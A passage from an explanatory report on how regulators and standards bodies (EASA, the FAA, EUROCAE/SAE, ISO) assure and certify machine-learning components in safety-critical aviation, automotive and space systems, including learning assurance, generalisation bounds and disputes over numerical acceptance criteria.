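The hybrid design had few inputs and an exact specification. Cofer expects the first safety-critical networks in aviation to be like this, taking a handful of sensor values, each with a fixed range. Engineers can justify the claim that such networks have no unintended behaviour by proof, other mathematics or extremely dense testing. He does not expect complex networks to meet that standard yet.

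These projects cannot show how often the combined methods succeed in industry. Researchers chose components that suited their methods, and companies have little reason to publish a safety case that failed. Even if five projects were a random sample and all had succeeded, a success rate as low as 55% would be compatible with the data at 95% confidence. None of the published results compares accidents or dangerous failures in service between components assured in this way and components that were only tested.

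## What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators must approve or reject a component before anyone has accident figures for it, so they ask for other evidence. A few of their documents on machine learning are binding law, but most are proposed rules, guidance on what an authority expects to see, or standards, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them.

In the European Union, the main binding law is the Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, but it sets no numerical thresholds. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, lawmakers expect technical experts to supply the details in voluntary standards.

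These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the Act obliges the EU to take them into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. Machinery has since moved to a similar arrangement. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took it out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a warehouse forklift whose emergency brake fails to recognise a person, the same hazard that SMIRK's developers analysed for a car.

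### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA first set out its expectations for aviation in guidance documents called concept papers. These focus on learning assurance, the planned work done to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements and perform well on new inputs.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the system. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, adapted this for neural networks in joint projects that they completed in 2020 and 2021. The result is W-shaped because engineers verify the model twice:

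1. They derive requirements for the component and its data from the system requirements.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and separate the training data from the test data.
3. They choose a learning algorithm and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model.
5. They convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model, integrate it and test it against the requirements.

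They also check independently that the earlier work on data and training was sound. If a model passes the first verification but fails the second, the conversion probably caused the failure, for example by rounding the weights to 8 bits.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe EASA's objectives for airborne machine learning. Besides meeting the objectives on data quality, developers must define performance metrics, check them on independent data, and show that converting the model does not degrade it. To get credit for the training process itself, they must qualify the training software. EASA is still exploring formal methods, runtime monitors and automatic test generation as ways to comply, and does not prescribe any of them.

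Objective LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a model's measured error rate $\hat E$ and its true error rate $E$:

$$\Pr\bigl(|E-\hat E| \le \eta\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For a finished model and $n$ independent fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\eta = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ at confidence $1-\delta$. About 18,400 examples are enough for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. A bound calculated from the training data is much harder to obtain, because it must hold for every model that training might have produced. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, which allow $2^{106{,}440}$ different models if each is stored in 8 bits. The simplest such bound then needs about 369 million examples for the same margin. Tighter theoretical bounds exist, but the MLEAP project found that some of the measures behind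 them can indicate better generalization when it is actually worse. Fresh test data are therefore the more dependable way to meet LM-04, as long as they resemble real use.

### Limits on criticality and on learning in service

Aviation engineers assign each hardware or software item a design assurance level according to the worst effect of its failure. The table gives the three highest levels, the usual limits for large aeroplanes and the failure-free hours that would support each limit at 95% confidence.

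| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

EASA will at first accept machine learning only at level C and below. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect the flight hours needed for level C in one year but would need 10,000 years for level A.

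This limit also rules out some components with the strongest evidence. A collision-avoidance network whose wrong advisory can cause a mid-air collision would normally need level A or B, although verifiers can prove properties of such networks in seconds. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not lower the level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system. Developers therefore cannot assume that a network counts as less critical because it has a conventional backup.

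EASA also bars a certified component from learning in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that developers must retrain offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change. In its guidance notice *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), the UK's Military Aviation Authority foresees significant certification challenges for systems that adjust their behaviour in use, and mentions conventionally developed safety monitors as a way to bound that behaviour.

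### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. According to EASA (2026), the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2), but not advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3).

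Organisations would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, and keep the training, validation and test data independent. They would also have to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. EASA plans to issue these provisions as detailed specifications, which are soft law. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect them to the existing regulations for each area of aviation.

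Public comments on EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. In June, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. The draft is guidance for later rules and does not extend NPA 2025-07.

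The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every neural network, including those with proved properties. EASA's guidance is less strict and requires developers to add other safety measures when they cannot fully explain a model's internal logic.

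EASA also proposes a principle for AI tools that companies use in their own work. A tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked. Under this principle, a company could use a language model to write a proof that the proof checker Lean then verifies, as in Vin and colleagues' drone example.

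### The joint aviation standard

Rules of this kind usually refer to an industry standard for the details. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working on one for machine learning since 2019, called ED-324 / ARP6983. It covers aircraft and air traffic management and follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's.

The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's standard has nearly the same limits as EASA's guidance. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes it as covering only supervised learning, models that do not change in service, and level C or its equivalent on the ground. Engineers must first analyse the hazards, and cannot use the standard if the analysis calls for a higher level. The first issue also excludes cybersecurity and human factors.

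The draft standard links safety to performance at stated thresholds, which engineers derive from each system's requirements. A deployed model counts as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A detector that misses 0.1% of objects can therefore be "correct" if its requirement allows that rate, so the standard's strictness depends on the requirements for each system.

The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE once listed a target of 31 December 2025, which the committee later moved to June 2026. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. Supporting material, worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027. EASA had wanted the standard in time for its own rulemaking.

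### Where the American approach differs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual products and plans to generalise later, whereas EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products. The FAA's 2024 roadmap, a guidance document, keeps existing certification methods wherever they work and starts with static models in less critical functions. Where existing methods do not work, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones in an "issue paper" for that project.

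Collins Aerospace took this route with a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how to show compliance. The requirements for the network were not eased on the grounds that it was part of a larger system.

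The FAA also objects that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. It wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the model: its precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence level, sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. Proofs can bound the sensitivity, tests can estimate the expected error, and coverage metrics can measure the completeness of the data.

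The FAA defines intended behaviour too broadly. It includes the output for any input inside the operational design domain, and treats only outputs for inputs outside it as unintended. If a steering network turned into a guardrail in slightly dimmer light, well inside its domain, that would count as intended behaviour. The error would have to appear under sensitivity or expected error instead.

The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce an unsafe model. But an inspector needs development records to learn whether the test data leaked into training, or whether 20 earlier models failed before this one passed. Measurements of the finished model cannot show either. The FAA and EASA are also closer than their disagreement suggests. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA as a member of the group that helped write EASA's proposal. Bezzecchi and colleagues,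 who work for aerospace companies, warn that without a common process manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice, at a cost that could keep it off the market.

### Road vehicles

The car industry already had two safety standards when it turned to machine learning. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a stored weight or a programming mistake that crops the camera image. ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat even though its hardware has no faults.

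ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a published specification, not a law. It also covers functions outside the scope of ISO 21448. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls outside that scope because it does not have to interpret its surroundings.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers make a project-specific safety argument. They derive safety requirements for the AI system, analyse and verify the data, test the component and then the integrated system, and weigh virtual tests against physical ones. After release, they collect field data, re-examine the argument periodically and revalidate any retrained model. The older standards still cover the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. The requirement in the BSI's stop-sign example, for instance, comes from a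 limit for the whole car.

The specification sets no general pass mark. ISO explains that it cannot give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly.

### General standards and the space handbook

General AI standards are even less specific. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers only guidance. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can find other methods to establish the necessary properties. No such methods are known for Class III. The report's suggestions include a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits and a mechanism that switches to another function. ISO and IEC have been developing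 a successor, TS 22440, whose first part is to contain requirements.

The report defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove. A network's mistake fits this definition, since the same image gives the same wrong answer until someone retrains the model. The numerical limits in ISO 26262 apply to random hardware failures, so engineers cannot simply apply them to the network. For the most critical functions, for example, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A network's failure rate describes how often it receives inputs in use that it gets wrong.

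ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023, describes how to choose formal methods for neural networks and use them to check robustness properties, such as whether an output stays stable when the input varies. Engineers still decide how much the input may vary.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42119-3, gives guidance on both static and dynamic methods of verification and validation. It covers formal methods, simulation and statistical evaluation as additions to ordinary testing. Engineers can use formal methods early in development, but they need a prototype for simulation. According to the draft, a test environment can also go out of date. For example, developers have tested self-driving cars mostly among human drivers, and a road full of other self-driving cars may require different behaviour. In October 2025 the draft went back to the committee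 instead of being published.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization issued a machine-learning handbook in 2024. Its handbooks are guidance, so a space project must follow one only if its contract requires it.

### The dispute over numerical criteria

| Document | Status | Methods or evidence | Who sets the acceptance limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, indirect for aircraft and cars | Testing, data governance | Left to standards and sector rules |
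| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rule | Learning assurance, monitoring in service | The organisation defines performance indicators |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance | W-shaped process, independent tests, generalisation bounds | The applicant, subject to EASA's approval |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft standard | W-shaped process | Each system's requirements |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | Guidance and project agreements | Measurements of the finished model | The FAA and the applicant |
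| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | Safety argument, tests, data analysis | The project |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Supervision, redundancy, tests | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard | Formal methods | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft guidance | Formal methods, simulation, evaluation | The developer |

When standards and regulators leave the limits open, applicants have difficulty knowing what is enough. Supporting the same failure limit takes about three times as many tests without a failure at 99.99% confidence as at 95%, so a company cannot plan its budget unless the regulator states the confidence level it expects. If no limit is set, the company may also choose one after seeing the results. Stefani and colleagues had to invent their own scale for rating how representative their data were. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in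 Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning components with confidence.

Fixed numerical requirements can also cause problems. If a regulator had required 90% neuron coverage in 2018, companies might still be working to meet that target, even though later experiments found neuron coverage to be a poor guide to faults. Developers can also meet a data coverage target without improving their data, by dividing the operating conditions into fewer and wider bins. A single limit on pixel changes would make little sense for both a runway camera and a system that reads handwritten digits.

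These objections apply mainly to limits on particular metrics. A limit on the outcome, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, does not depend on the technology, and aviation has used such limits for decades. Regulators could set the tolerable failure rate and the confidence level, and require developers to commit to their other limits before the final tests.

DO-178C, the standard for conventional aviation software, assigns no failure rate to a program and instead requires stricter development work at higher assurance levels. One reason to treat learned components differently is that EASA and ED-324 currently admit them only at level C and below, where a fleet can collect enough hours to check a failure rate directly.

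Project agreements could supply the more specific numbers. In an issue paper, the FAA tells one applicant what will count as sufficient, but usually only the agency and the company see the paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend more detailed policy papers for common uses, so that other companies can see what to expect. Regulators could revise a paper on runway detection, for example, without reopening a standard that covers all of aviation.
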